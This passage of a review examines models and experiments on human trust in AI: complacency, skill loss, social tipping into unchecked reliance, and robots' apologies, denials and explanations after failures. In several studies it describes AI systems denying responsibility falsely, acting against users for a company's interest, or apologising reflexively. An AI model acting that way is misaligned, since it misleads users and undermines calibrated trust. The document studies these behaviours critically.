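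Some tools meant to help people check AI answers may strengthen the loop. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting information for judging AI-generated answers. When a language model provided an explanation and recommended a decision, people accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. They trusted the explanation no more than the other kinds of support, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more. One interpretation in the paper is that people inferred this AI was more accurate because they had accepted more of its answers. If that is right, relying on the AI raised people's trust in it without any new evidence that it was reliable.

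### Skill as a second stock

Noticing an error takes ability as well as effort. Ability is also a stock, because practice builds it up and disuse drains it. Bainbridge described how experienced operators in process plants may lose their skill after a long time monitoring an automatic controller. If they have to take over, they may set the process oscillating, and they will find it hard to tell whether the readings reflect a fault in the plant or their own mistake. Something has usually gone wrong already by then, which makes the job harder. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

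Skill can be added to the illustration by multiplying the chance of noticing a failure by *S*, the share of errors that the person can recognise when they check. The switch to full trust then comes at *p* = 1 − *a*/(*bS*), which is 0.75 as before when *S* is 1, but 0.69 when *S* falls to 0.8. Once the user of a 70 percent reliable system can recognise fewer than five errors in six, the system's reliability is above the switch point, and the user's trust climbs to 1 although the system hasn't changed.

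Checking is a form of practice, so complacency can drain both stocks. An experiment by Manzey and colleagues fits this. Participants worked by hand, then with an aid, then by hand again. People with less automated aids improved at controlling the system manually, but those with the most automated aid, which diagnosed faults and carried out the repairs, did not. They did improve at diagnosing faults, as much as people who had never had an aid. They had continued to cross-check most of the aid's diagnoses, which may have kept them in practice.

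### The enrichment paradox model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model of skill loss with two variables that both run from 0 to 1. *H* is human capability, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The AI's own capability, *K*, is fixed. The equations are:

rate of change of *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

rate of change of *D* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

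In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and forget at rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. Learning also depends on existing capability, so people who know little learn slowly. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows someone with no capability to start learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are, at a rate set by γ. The parameter δ represents social pressure to conform.

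The model has two stable states when *K* is below 1. People either keep their full capability and delegate nothing (*H* = 1, *D* = 0) or delegate everything and have no capability left (*H* = 0, *D* = 1). An unstable balance point, called a saddle, lies between these states, on the boundary between starting positions that lead to independence and those that lead to dependence. As *K* rises to 1, the saddle merges with the independent state, which then stops being stable. The model also has an unstable point where both variables are zero, but it disappears when ε is above zero.

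Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. The "paradox" is that a better AI leaves people worse off when they have to work without it. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

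The equations alone tip only when *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain that the threshold drops to 0.85 because random variation pushes people across the boundary earlier, much as a lucky run can bring a user to full trust in the checking illustration. The starting point matters too. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegated about a tenth of their tasks, so an AI rated 0.85 was better than they were from the start. When people start at 0.95 and delegate only 2 percent of their tasks, the equations without random variation keep them near full capability for any *K* below 1.

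The claim that dependence is practically irreversible is weaker still. Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from zero to half capability without AI would take about 2,000 time units, but elsewhere they give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε. Solving their equation with their baseline values gives about 92. In their estimate of 2,000, they seem to ignore that learning speeds up as capability returns. Under full delegation, capability also takes about 92 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, so people in this model can relearn about as quickly as they forget. They remain dependent because they keep delegating while the AI is available.

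The model also has no variable for trust or checking. In it, people respond to the true difference between *K* and *H*, as if they always knew how good the AI was. Adding trust to the model could make the outcome worse, because people might delegate to an AI that is less capable than they are. But noticing an error could also make them take tasks back, which the model doesn't allow for.

### Comparing the model with measured skill loss

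Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β from four sets of earlier results:

| Setting | Result they used | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Students with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than a control group on exams without it, after four sessions | Students may have learned less, not lost a skill they had |
| Colonoscopy | Detection without AI fell by 21 percent after 12 weeks of AI assistance | One comparison over time |
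| Navigation | GPS use and spatial memory had a correlation of −0.68 over three years | A correlation doesn't give the size of a loss, which they put at 30 percent |
| Aviation | 38 percent of pilots failed basic situational awareness tasks | The share of people who fail is not the share of skill lost |

The colonoscopy study (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to what the model describes, because its 19 endoscopists were experienced and so had a skill to lose. The study measured how often they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The drop in that rate matters for patients, but other changes during the same period could have contributed to it.

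It is also a single drop, which isn't enough to show how skill declines over time. Park and colleagues assume that skill decays exponentially, which gives a forgetting rate of 2 percent a week. At that rate, detection would be down by about 64 percent after a year of AI assistance. But the result would fit equally well with a quick loss of 21 percent and no further decline, perhaps because doctors had become used to waiting for the AI to point things out. Later measurements could distinguish these two patterns, and measurements after the AI was withdrawn would show how quickly the skill returns.

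Park and colleagues also fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The equation fit closely with only three parameters. But they acknowledge that the data can't establish a cause, and many other things affect a country's scores. The fit also couldn't test the feedback that produces the threshold, because delegation was an input rather than something the model predicted. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

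The evidence is stronger for the simpler claim that unused skills fade. Which skills fade depends on what people stop doing. In the aviation studies that Park and colleagues cite, pilots kept most of their manual flying skill but lost some of the cognitive skills that automation had taken over. In AutoCAMS, manual control suffered while diagnosis held up.

Practicing without AI helps maintain capability, but a little practice may not be enough. In the simulation with a *K* of 0.90, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raised capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but 0.31 is still less than a third of the maximum. Capability passed 0.5 only when people did 40 percent of tasks themselves. Outages also helped because they forced people to work without AI.

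An outage affects trust differently from a wrong answer, though. Bainbridge advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Giving control back to the operator from time to time avoids this problem and can also prevent complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which reproduces the effect in a computer model. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

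## Can a whole population of users tip into unchecked reliance?

At work, people learn about a system from their own results and see how colleagues use it. Someone who sees everyone else paste AI answers into reports without checking them may decide that checking is unnecessary, or that it makes them look slow. If they stop checking, the next colleague sees one more person who doesn't check. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) asks whether this loop can lead a whole population to rely on AI without checking it, even if the AI stays the same.

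### Solve, accept or verify

Biswas simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks. For each task, a person can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify the AI's answer. A right answer scores 1, a partly right one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

Trust is the score a person expects the AI's next answer to get. Accepting the answer is worth this score minus a small penalty. Verifying it gives a chance to catch or improve a bad answer, but carries a larger penalty, especially on hard tasks. The value of working alone depends on the person's ability. People tend to choose the most valuable action, and a number *k* sets how strong this tendency is. If *k* is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the most valuable action. Biswas mostly uses a *k* of 10.

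People then update their trust. Users who verify the answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked get weaker evidence that is biased toward optimism, much as complacent users do when they miss failures.

Other people influence a user in two ways. Through *social learning*, users take account of their neighbours' experiences with the AI. Through *social proof*, users find accepting answers unchecked more attractive when they see their neighbours do it, whatever that reveals about the AI. Biswas models social proof by raising the value of accepting by *s* times the share of neighbours who accepted unchecked last time. If *s* is 0.3 and all of a user's neighbours accepted unchecked, the value of accepting rises by 0.3, almost a third of the value of a right answer.

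Social learning alone makes people's trust more alike without raising the average. If two people with trust of 0.4 and 0.8 weigh each other's views equally with their own, both end up at 0.6. Biswas measures overreliance as the points lost per task on answers accepted unchecked. With a poor AI, hard tasks and no social proof, overreliance was 0.30 to 0.31, whether or not the network had a few very well-connected people. With social proof, it was about 0.51. Well-connected people made a difference when they passed on opinions instead of experiences. If they were cautious, average trust fell from 0.53 to 0.46 and overreliance from 0.30 to 0.27.

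### The tipping condition

To find out when social proof could cause a sudden change, Biswas reduces the model to one choice, between accepting unchecked and being careful. Let *c* be the advantage of care, meaning how much more the careful option is worth before social proof counts. If a share *u* of the population accepts unchecked, accepting is ahead by *su* − *c*. In equilibrium:

*u* = σ(*k*(*su* − *c*))

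Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A share *u* is an equilibrium if people who see that share of others accept without checking choose to do so in the same proportion.

On a graph, equilibria are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. The curve can cross three times only if it is somewhere steeper than the diagonal, which has a slope of 1. The logistic function has a maximum slope of 1/4, so the curve has a maximum slope of *ks*/4, which exceeds 1 only when *ks* is above 4. Below that, each extra person who accepts the output without checking it leads, on average, fewer than one other person to do the same, and the influence dies out.

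The steep part of the curve must also lie close enough to the diagonal, and *c* determines its position. If care has a large advantage, almost everyone is careful whatever others do, and if it has little or none, almost everyone accepts. The limits are the values of *c* at which the curve just touches the diagonal:

- the curve touches at *u* = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(*ks*)));
- the corresponding limits are *c* = *su* − (1/*k*) ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)).

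With *k* = 10 and *s* = 0.6, *ks* is 6. The curve then touches at shares of 0.21 and 0.79, and *c* must lie between about 0.26 and 0.34. At *c* = 0.3 the equilibria are about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. The middle one is unstable, so if 49 percent of people start out accepting without checking, the share falls to 7 percent, and if 51 percent do, it rises to 93 percent. Two departments that differ only slightly in their starting share could therefore end up with opposite habits.

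Within this interval there is also hysteresis. Suppose deadlines gradually reduce the advantage of care, and managers later restore it:

| Advantage of care (*c*) | Share accepting unchecked as *c* falls | Share accepting unchecked as *c* rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 88% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.27 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 96% |

A drop from 0.27 to 0.25 ends careful work almost completely, and going back to 0.27 does not restore it.

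### No sudden jump in the full simulation

In the full simulation, raising the strength of social proof, *s*, from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of tasks that people verified from 0.29 to 0.002 and increased overreliance from 0.30 to 0.52. People's trust in the AI was only about 0.5 in this setting, which suggests that its answers earned about half marks. If so, an overreliance of 0.52 means that people accepted nearly all of the AI's answers.

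But the change was smooth. Biswas ran the simulation from low-trust and high-trust starts, and both populations ended in the same place at every value of *s*, even with a *k* of 30. There was no hysteresis, although *ks* reached 6 in the main runs and 18 in the more decisive ones. Biswas attributes this to differences in skill, chance in a finite population, and changes in the advantage of care as trust changes. If people reach their tipping points at different times, the population shifts gradually.

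There may also be a simpler reason. In the published figures, overreliance was already 0.30 without social proof, more than half its apparent maximum, so people seem to have accepted nearly 60 percent of answers unchecked from the beginning. This corresponds to a *c* of about −0.03 in the reduced equation, which has two stable states only if *c* is positive. With *c* at −0.03, unchecked acceptance rises smoothly to 96 percent at *s* = 0.3 and 99.8 percent at *s* = 0.6. This roughly matches the simulation, in which people verified 4 percent and 0.2 percent of tasks. The simulation is therefore a weak test of whether a population can tip when most of its members start out careful.

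Biswas expects unchecked reliance to build up gradually in practice, which would make it harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

The assumption of social proof has some support. According to *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experimental study of social norms and AI use, Bogard and Shu (2022) found that algorithm aversion could reverse when the social norm favoured using algorithms. But that finding is about use, and someone can copy a colleague's use of AI and still check its answers. It is also often hard to see whether colleagues check, so if people assume they don't, social proof could reduce checking even in an office where most people do it.

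### Why cheaper checking helped least

Biswas tested three interventions in a population with an *s* of 0.3, where the AI was poor and the tasks were hard. Regret is the value a person loses per task compared with making the best choice.

| Condition | Overreliance | Tasks verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.49 | 4% | 0.22 |
| People see others verifying | 0.00 | 100% | 0.07 |
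| Social proof reduced by 40% | 0.39 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking costs 75% less | not given | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking easier had little effect because it didn't reduce the influence of social proof. On a typical hard task, it saved about 0.11 points per check, while social proof added almost 0.3 points to the value of accepting an answer unchecked. Regret rose slightly, probably because easier checking improved the best available choice, so people who still didn't check fell further short of it.

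Making verification visible creates the same loop in the opposite direction, since each person who verifies encourages others to do so. The comparison is uneven, though, because Biswas gave visible verification a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of the social proof it had to overcome. Weaker versions produced only a partial recovery. At a strength of 1.0, everyone verified on every task, so the remaining regret of 0.07 came entirely from tasks where accepting the answer or working alone would have been better.

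The ranking may not hold in other settings. In a separate sensitivity analysis with the same poor AI and hard tasks, the effort of verification affected overreliance more than any other parameter. Making checking easier may therefore work better where social proof is weak.

### Imitation without tipping, and tipping without imitation

People can influence each other's checking without creating a second stable state. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), each person's checking rises linearly with their neighbours' checking, and there is exactly one equilibrium if the influence is below a critical strength. For example, if each person would make one unit of effort alone and adds half of their neighbours' average effort, everyone settles at two units, even if nobody checks at first. Biswas's reduced equation can have three equilibria because its response is S-shaped.

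Conversely, a sudden drop in checking doesn't prove that people are copying each other. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models one rational worker who decides how much to delegate and how carefully to verify. For a given level of checking, each extra task delegated brings the same gain or loss, so the worker's best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can therefore switch a worker from checking to accepting. In an office of very similar workers, an update to the AI could lead most to stop checking in the same week, even if none of them saw what the others were doing.

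Individual feedback can also split a population. Park and colleagues' model of skill loss includes social pressure, but its two stable states, independence and dependence, remain even when that pressure is zero. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same two outcomes in a similar model without social pressure. The split arises because people adjust how much they delegate based on how well the AI performs. If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, only one stable level of skill remains.

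### Three other population models

Three other models cover different parts of the problem. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study users and the companies that create AI. Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, studies doctors whose hospital introduces an AI tool. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, study public trust in AI that governments use.

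| | Bashir and colleagues | Ercole | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players or variables | Users who may check; creators of safe or unsafe AI | Doctors who adopt fully, partly or not at all | Public trust; intensity of controversy |
| Equilibria | Safe AI that everyone adopts; unsafe AI that everyone adopts; unsafe AI that nobody adopts | Everyone adopts partly; everyone adopts fully | One level of trust and controversy |
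| Main stability condition | Safe AI: the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety | Full adoption: a doctor's share of the collective benefit exceeds the extra costs | Controversy fades faster than it feeds itself |
| Assumption that does the work | Checking costs users something even when AI is safe | The main benefit needs many full adopters | All responses are linear |

These results, like Biswas's, are theoretical. The researchers chose the numbers to explore how each mechanism works and did not fit them to data on how people use AI, so the thresholds are not forecasts.

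### Free riding on other people's checks

Bashir and colleagues define trust as reduced checking. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) developed this definition in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* so that researchers could observe trust in behaviour. Trust in this sense differs from trust as an attitude, because a user who is too busy to check also counts as trusting.

The model is an *evolutionary game*, in which people copy strategies that bring others higher payoffs. Users follow one of five strategies:

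- always adopt the AI and never check;
- never adopt it;
- check every round and stop using the AI after an unsafe result;
- check every round until the AI has been safe three times running, then check a quarter of the time;
- check every round until it has been unsafe three times running, then mostly stop looking.

Creators choose between safe AI, which costs more to build, and unsafe AI, which carries a penalty. In the main example, a creator earns 4 per round from a user and safety costs 0.5, leaving 3.5. The penalty is 0.1, so unsafe AI earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks. Users who check leave after the first of ten rounds, so unsafe AI earns an average of 0.39 per round from them. If everyone either checks or always adopts, safe AI is more profitable as long as at least 11 percent of users check.

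This minority protects everyone, but that protection also weakens the incentive to check. While AI is safe, users who never check get the same benefit without the effort, so others copy them until too few checkers remain. Economists call this *free riding*. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) makes a related argument, mostly in words, that unchecked delegation can suit each individual while lowering the standards of knowledge that everyone shares. Hila proposes that institutions set norms that commit people to checking.

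In Bashir and colleagues' simulations, users gained a benefit of 4 from safe AI, and the outcome depended on the cost of checking. When that cost was low, all creators soon built safe AI. At a cost of 0.5, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, creators switched to unsafe AI, and users then abandoned it. Even when checking has a low cost, universal safety may not last, because in their analysis the researchers found no stable state in which all AI is safe when the penalty is lower than the cost of safety.

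If the penalty for unsafe AI is higher than the cost of safety, there is a stable state in which all AI is safe and nobody checks it. Unchecked reliance does no harm there, because creators would lose more from the penalty than they would save by skipping safety. This requires someone other than users to detect unsafe AI, since creators in the model pay the penalty even when no user is checking. If unsafe AI does users net harm, a state in which all users reject AI is also stable, so two populations under the same rules could end up with opposite outcomes.

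Safe AI can survive higher checking costs when users and creators experiment a little at random. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and creators who learn by trial and error. At a checking cost of 2, 56 percent of creators still built safe AI when users and creators tried a random strategy 10 percent of the time, but safe AI died out when they did so 1 percent of the time. Random choices keep some users checking even when checking isn't worthwhile for them.

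### The partial-adoption trap

In Ercole's model, people can use an AI tool without changing how they work. Ercole's example is an AI scribe that writes up consultations. A doctor who partly adopts it saves time on notes. A doctor who fully adopts it also reorganises appointments to see more patients, but this works badly while the booking system and colleagues keep to the old schedule. The clinic gets most of the benefit only after enough doctors have fully adopted it.

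Partial adoption is stable because it has immediate advantages and because a doctor who adopts fully alone bears the disruption without the collective benefit. Full adoption is also stable if each doctor's share of that benefit exceeds the extra disruption plus the immediate advantages of partial adoption. Suppose the collective benefit appears all at once when effective adoption reaches 60 percent, with each partial adopter counting as a fifth of a full one. If every doctor has adopted at least partly, the tipping point is half of them adopting fully. If only 45 percent do, the clinic slides back to partial adoption, although every doctor would still be counted as a user in a survey.

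Ercole therefore recommends introducing such tools to whole teams, because a team can pass the tipping point locally. In the model, full adoption becomes easier while adoption is above the tipping point, and it does not become harder again afterwards. A failed pilot therefore makes the next attempt easier only if it got past the tipping point.

In this model, trust means doctors' trust in the hospital's promise to share the gains. The hospital keeps its promise only if the weight it places on the next period, from 0 to 1, is at least *V*/(*V* + κ), where *V* is the gain and κ measures the damage to its reputation from breaking the promise. If *V* and κ are equal, the weight must be at least 0.5, and if *V* is nine times as large as κ, at least 0.9. The promise is therefore hardest to believe for the most valuable tools. Doctors who expect the hospital to keep the gains for itself won't fully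 adopt the tool, so no gains appear and the hospital can't prove them wrong.

### When public trust recovers from controversy

Lai and colleagues model a population that hears about controversies over AI in public services. Each person's trust depends on their neighbours' trust, their own initial trust and how much controversy they perceive. Controversy has a baseline level and leads to more controversy, as when one scandal prompts journalists to look for others. People also remember it for a while. In the model, γ is the share of that memory that remains after each period, and β is the amount that current controversy adds to it.

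A disturbance dies out exactly when the *spectral radius*, which measures the long-run growth of deviations from equilibrium, is below 1. Here it is close to γ + β. If the sum is 0.9, a disturbance shrinks by about a tenth each period and halves in about 7 periods. At 0.99 it takes about 69 periods to halve, and above 1 it grows. In simulations with a γ of 0.5, the boundary between shrinking and growing was at a β of about 0.50.

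Initial trust affects where trust settles but not whether it recovers, so trust can be high but fragile, or low but stable. A single scandal, however large, can't move the population from recovery to collapse because it doesn't change γ, β or the other parameters, but a lasting change in how the media amplify controversies could.

Trust has little effect on where the boundary lies. Lai and colleagues assumed that more trusted systems attract more attention and hence more controversy, but making this effect ten times as strong moved the boundary by less than 0.001. In the range they tested, stability depends almost entirely on how strongly controversy generates more controversy and how long people remember it.

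Every response in the model is linear, so it has no tipping points between two stable levels of trust, though Lai and colleagues acknowledge that real trust probably has them. They also warn against treating recovery as a sign that a system deserves trust, since controversy can fade when people give up complaining as well as when officials fix the problem.

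## Do apologies, explanations, denials and promises work?

A system that has just failed can respond before it performs again. A satnav might apologise for a wrong turn, and a chatbot might explain why it misread a question. Researchers call this *trust repair*. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines it as an act by an autonomous system in response to a violation that lowers trust. Models such as Lee and Moray's have no term for such an act, because they assume that only performance changes trust. An apology does not change performance, so if it restores trust, it must do so in some other way.

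### Four strategies

Most studies compare some of the same four strategies. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) lists them as apologies, denials, explanations and promises. ScienceBlog gives an example of each from an experiment in which 164 people checked a robot's work in a virtual environment. The robot loaded boxes onto a conveyor belt and sometimes picked the wrong one.

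| Strategy | What the robot said | How it could restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | It expresses regret |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | It puts the blame elsewhere |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | It tells the person what happened |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | It raises expectations of future performance |

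The first three rows follow the definitions in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

The explanation in this experiment names the error but not its cause. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that detailed, specific explanations restore trust better than generic acknowledgements. Two studies of "explanation" may therefore test quite different things. The strategies also overlap, because a full apology usually includes an intention to avoid the mistake in future, which is close to a promise. *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (2021), a University of Michigan School of Information press release about this experiment, reports that the effect of a strategy often depended on how humanlike the robot looked.

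### Competence, integrity and blame

Predictions about which strategy should work come mostly from research on trust between people. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) distinguished failures of competence, where someone lacks the skill for a task, from failures of integrity, where someone breaks principles that the other person cares about. Their participants acted as managers hiring a tax accountant and watched a video of a candidate whose references had accused them of filing a tax return incorrectly. The accusation suggested either incompetence or dishonesty, depending on the version, and the candidate either apologised or denied it. According to Quinn's (2018) summary in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, apologies repaired trust better after competence failures and denials repaired it better after integrity failures.

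*Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) explains why the better response depends on the type of failure. People treat one good performance as a reliable sign of skill, but may blame a bad one on circumstances. They judge honesty the opposite way, treating one dishonest act as a reliable sign of dishonesty and giving little weight to one honest act. An apology expresses remorse and an intention to improve, but it also admits guilt. After a competence failure, the remorse and the intention to improve count for more than the admission. After an integrity failure, the admission does so much damage that a denial is the better choice.

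*Attribution theory*, which concerns how people explain events, offers a more general account. It classifies perceived causes by whether they lie inside or outside whoever failed, whether they will persist, and whether anyone could have controlled them. A denial places the cause outside. A promise suggests the cause will not persist. An apology accepts an internal cause but implies that it won't recur, and an explanation can change any of these beliefs, depending on its content. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that apologies, compensation and structural changes restore trust between people by making the cause of the violation seem less likely to recur.

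This account also shows when repair would improve calibration. If a satnav sent a driver down a road closed for roadworks that ended yesterday, the error is weak evidence about tomorrow's journey, and a driver who learns this has good reason to trust the satnav again. But if the satnav can't recognise closed roads at all, the same explanation would be false, and any trust it restored could become trust debt.

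Even between people, denials don't always repair trust better than apologies after integrity violations. They did in the two experiments in *Denials and apologies*, with 465 participants. But Zhang cites a 2009 study by Utz and colleagues in which eBay buyers found a plain apology more believable than a denial after both kinds of violation. Zhang also cites a study of privacy breaches in which apologies worked better than denials for every type of violation, and denials were sometimes worse than no response. Kim and colleagues themselves found that both strategies, especially denials, could backfire if the facts later contradicted them.

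Two findings give further reason to doubt that the theory applies to machines. The theory assumes that people give more weight to good performances than to bad ones when judging competence, but in Yang and colleagues' memory task, a failure by the automated aid changed trust about three times as much as a success. Reich and colleagues found that people assume algorithms can't learn from their mistakes, which would give them little reason to believe a machine's promise to do better.

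### What studies with a control group found

The best overall evidence is a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, *Repairing Trust in Robots?* (2025), which combined 22 studies of human-robot interaction with 3,763 participants. It compared each strategy with no repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that the combined effect was statistically significant but small, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was too small to be practically meaningful.

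The control group matters because trust can recover without any attempt to repair it. Annoyance fades, and people who gave an unusually low rating often give a less extreme one next time. Suppose trust falls from 75 to 55 after a failure, then rises to 63 after an apology. The apology seems to have recovered 8 of the 20 lost points, or 40 percent. But if trust in a robot that said nothing would have risen to 60 over the same period, the apology recovered only 3 points, or 15 percent. Researchers need the silent robot as a comparison to tell how much of the recovery the apology caused.

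A small effect also helps explain why individual studies disagree. In their 2022 review, Esterwood and Robert counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't, and one in which it did harm. The studies in the meta-analysis had an average of 171 participants. Suppose an apology truly raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, and a study divides 171 people evenly between an apologetic robot and a silent one. Such a study would find a statistically significant benefit only about a quarter of the time. In about one in ten, the people who heard the apology would trust the robot less than the others did. Chance could therefore produce much of the disagreement even if apologies always had the same effect.

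*Oops, I Did It Again* reports that earlier studies have consistently found explanations, apologies and promises to be the most effective strategies, and that combining an explanation with an apology is among the best. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, at least for apologies and explanations, because the best of several strategies can still have a small effect.

An average can also hide larger effects in particular situations. An apology might help after one kind of failure and harm trust after another, as Kim and colleagues' theory predicts.

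### Does the kind of failure matter?

Quinn tested the theory with a simulated taxi service. Participants acted as drivers choosing customers, with help from an automated system called TED. They completed two blocks of 200 trials, and TED failed 40 times in each. In the competence block, its messages attributed the failures to technical problems, such as losing access to traffic data. In the integrity block, they revealed that TED had sent the customer a different driver to serve the company's interests. TED apologised after every failure for some participants and denied responsibility after every failure for the rest. Quinn analysed ratings from 65 students, who marked their trust from 0 to 100 after each block:

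| TED's response | Mean trust after competence failures | Mean trust after integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

When the response to a failure was an apology, trust was 8 points lower after integrity failures than after competence failures, a statistically significant difference. When the response was a denial, trust was 4 points higher after integrity failures, but this difference could be due to chance. Quinn concludes that apologies repair trust after competence failures and damage it after integrity failures.

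The first half of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because no group used a version of TED that said nothing. The comparison between the strategies is also weak. Apologies were only 3 points ahead of denials after competence failures and almost 10 points behind after integrity failures. With about 32 people in each group, the larger gap could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08, calculated from Quinn's means and standard deviations).

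It is also unclear whether participants saw the integrity failures as failures of integrity. Quinn asked the first 20 participants to rate TED's integrity from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.3 after both kinds of failure. Participants may have reacted to what the apologies revealed. One apology told the driver that TED had sent a better-rated taxi to help the company's reputation. A driver who reads this learns that TED will probably do the same again, which is the belief a repair should remove.

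*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) supports this interpretation. In that experiment, after the team ran into a hazard, a partner told some participants that it had failed to detect the threat and told others that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route because the mission came first. Explaining the error repaired every dimension of trustworthiness, but explaining the choice repaired only perceptions of ability, and participants still doubted the partner's integrity and its concern for them. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

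People can distinguish a robot's integrity from its competence when its behaviour makes the difference obvious. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, participants played games with Pepper, a humanoid robot that either played badly or cheated. Cheating lowered their moral trust more than bad play did, while bad play had the larger effect on their trust in its performance. Denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation after both kinds of failure, so this experiment doesn't support denial as the remedy for a breach of integrity. Zhang, by contrast, reports that *I Don't Believe You* (2019), another robot experiment, found the same pattern as Kim and colleagues.

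### Is a response better than silence?

Zhang's own experiment did include a silent robot. Students watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, answering questions about a prescription as a healthcare assistant. They imagined that they were the person talking to it. The robot made one of three types of mistake, which Zhang calls logic, semantic and syntax failures, terms that come from a classification of programmers' errors. It then did one of four things:

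- apologised and took the blame;
- apologised and put the blame on something else;
- denied responsibility;
- said nothing.

There was also a video with no mistake. The 291 students each watched three of the 13 videos, which gave 743 usable observations.

After logic failures, people trusted the robot more if it apologised and took the blame than if it denied responsibility. The choice between these responses explained only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in trust. *Sorry, it was my fault* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that taking the blame worked better than denial but not better than apologising while blaming an outside cause. Denial was worse than saying nothing.

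None of the responses restored the robot's reputation for competence. People rated it less competent in every video with a mistake than in the video without one.

A companion experiment by some of the same researchers, with 1,027 observations, tested the same four responses after each of the same three types of failure. The apology that took the blame again worked best. The effect of failure type was less consistent. Logic failures damaged trust the most in this experiment, but the type of failure made no significant difference in the 743-observation study. Both experiments were online, and participants in the study with the prescription videos had nothing to lose from the robot's mistake.

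Denials may have done so badly here because the students had just watched the robot make the mistake and could see that its denial was false. In Quinn's taxi task, where denials did reasonably well, drivers had no way to check TED's claim that the company had forced it to send someone else. The managers in Kim and colleagues' study couldn't check the accountant's denial either. Automation often fails in front of its user, and a denial then adds an untrue statement to the original error.

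Apologies can also lose their value if a language-model assistant apologises whenever a user objects, even when the objection is mistaken. The user then can't tell from the apology whether the answer was wrong, and the apology gives them no reason to expect a better answer next time. An explanation the user can check, such as a corrected calculation, would be more informative.

Robots can also offer something more practical than words. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) compared five responses, including compensation and silence, in an online collaborative task where a robot repeatedly let its partner down. Compensation worked best, increasing people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and reducing their discomfort. It may work partly because it changes the outcome as well as the person's view of the robot. In the memory task, people lost less trust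 over wrong advice when it did them no harm, so they might also forgive a robot that makes up for the loss, even without expecting it to make fewer mistakes.

### Restored trust or politeness?

An experiment with a construction robot shows what an apology restores and what it leaves damaged. For Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 university students worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm and a small screen. In one task it brought them foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task, the robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their overall trust from 0 to 100 at each stage:

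| Stage | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

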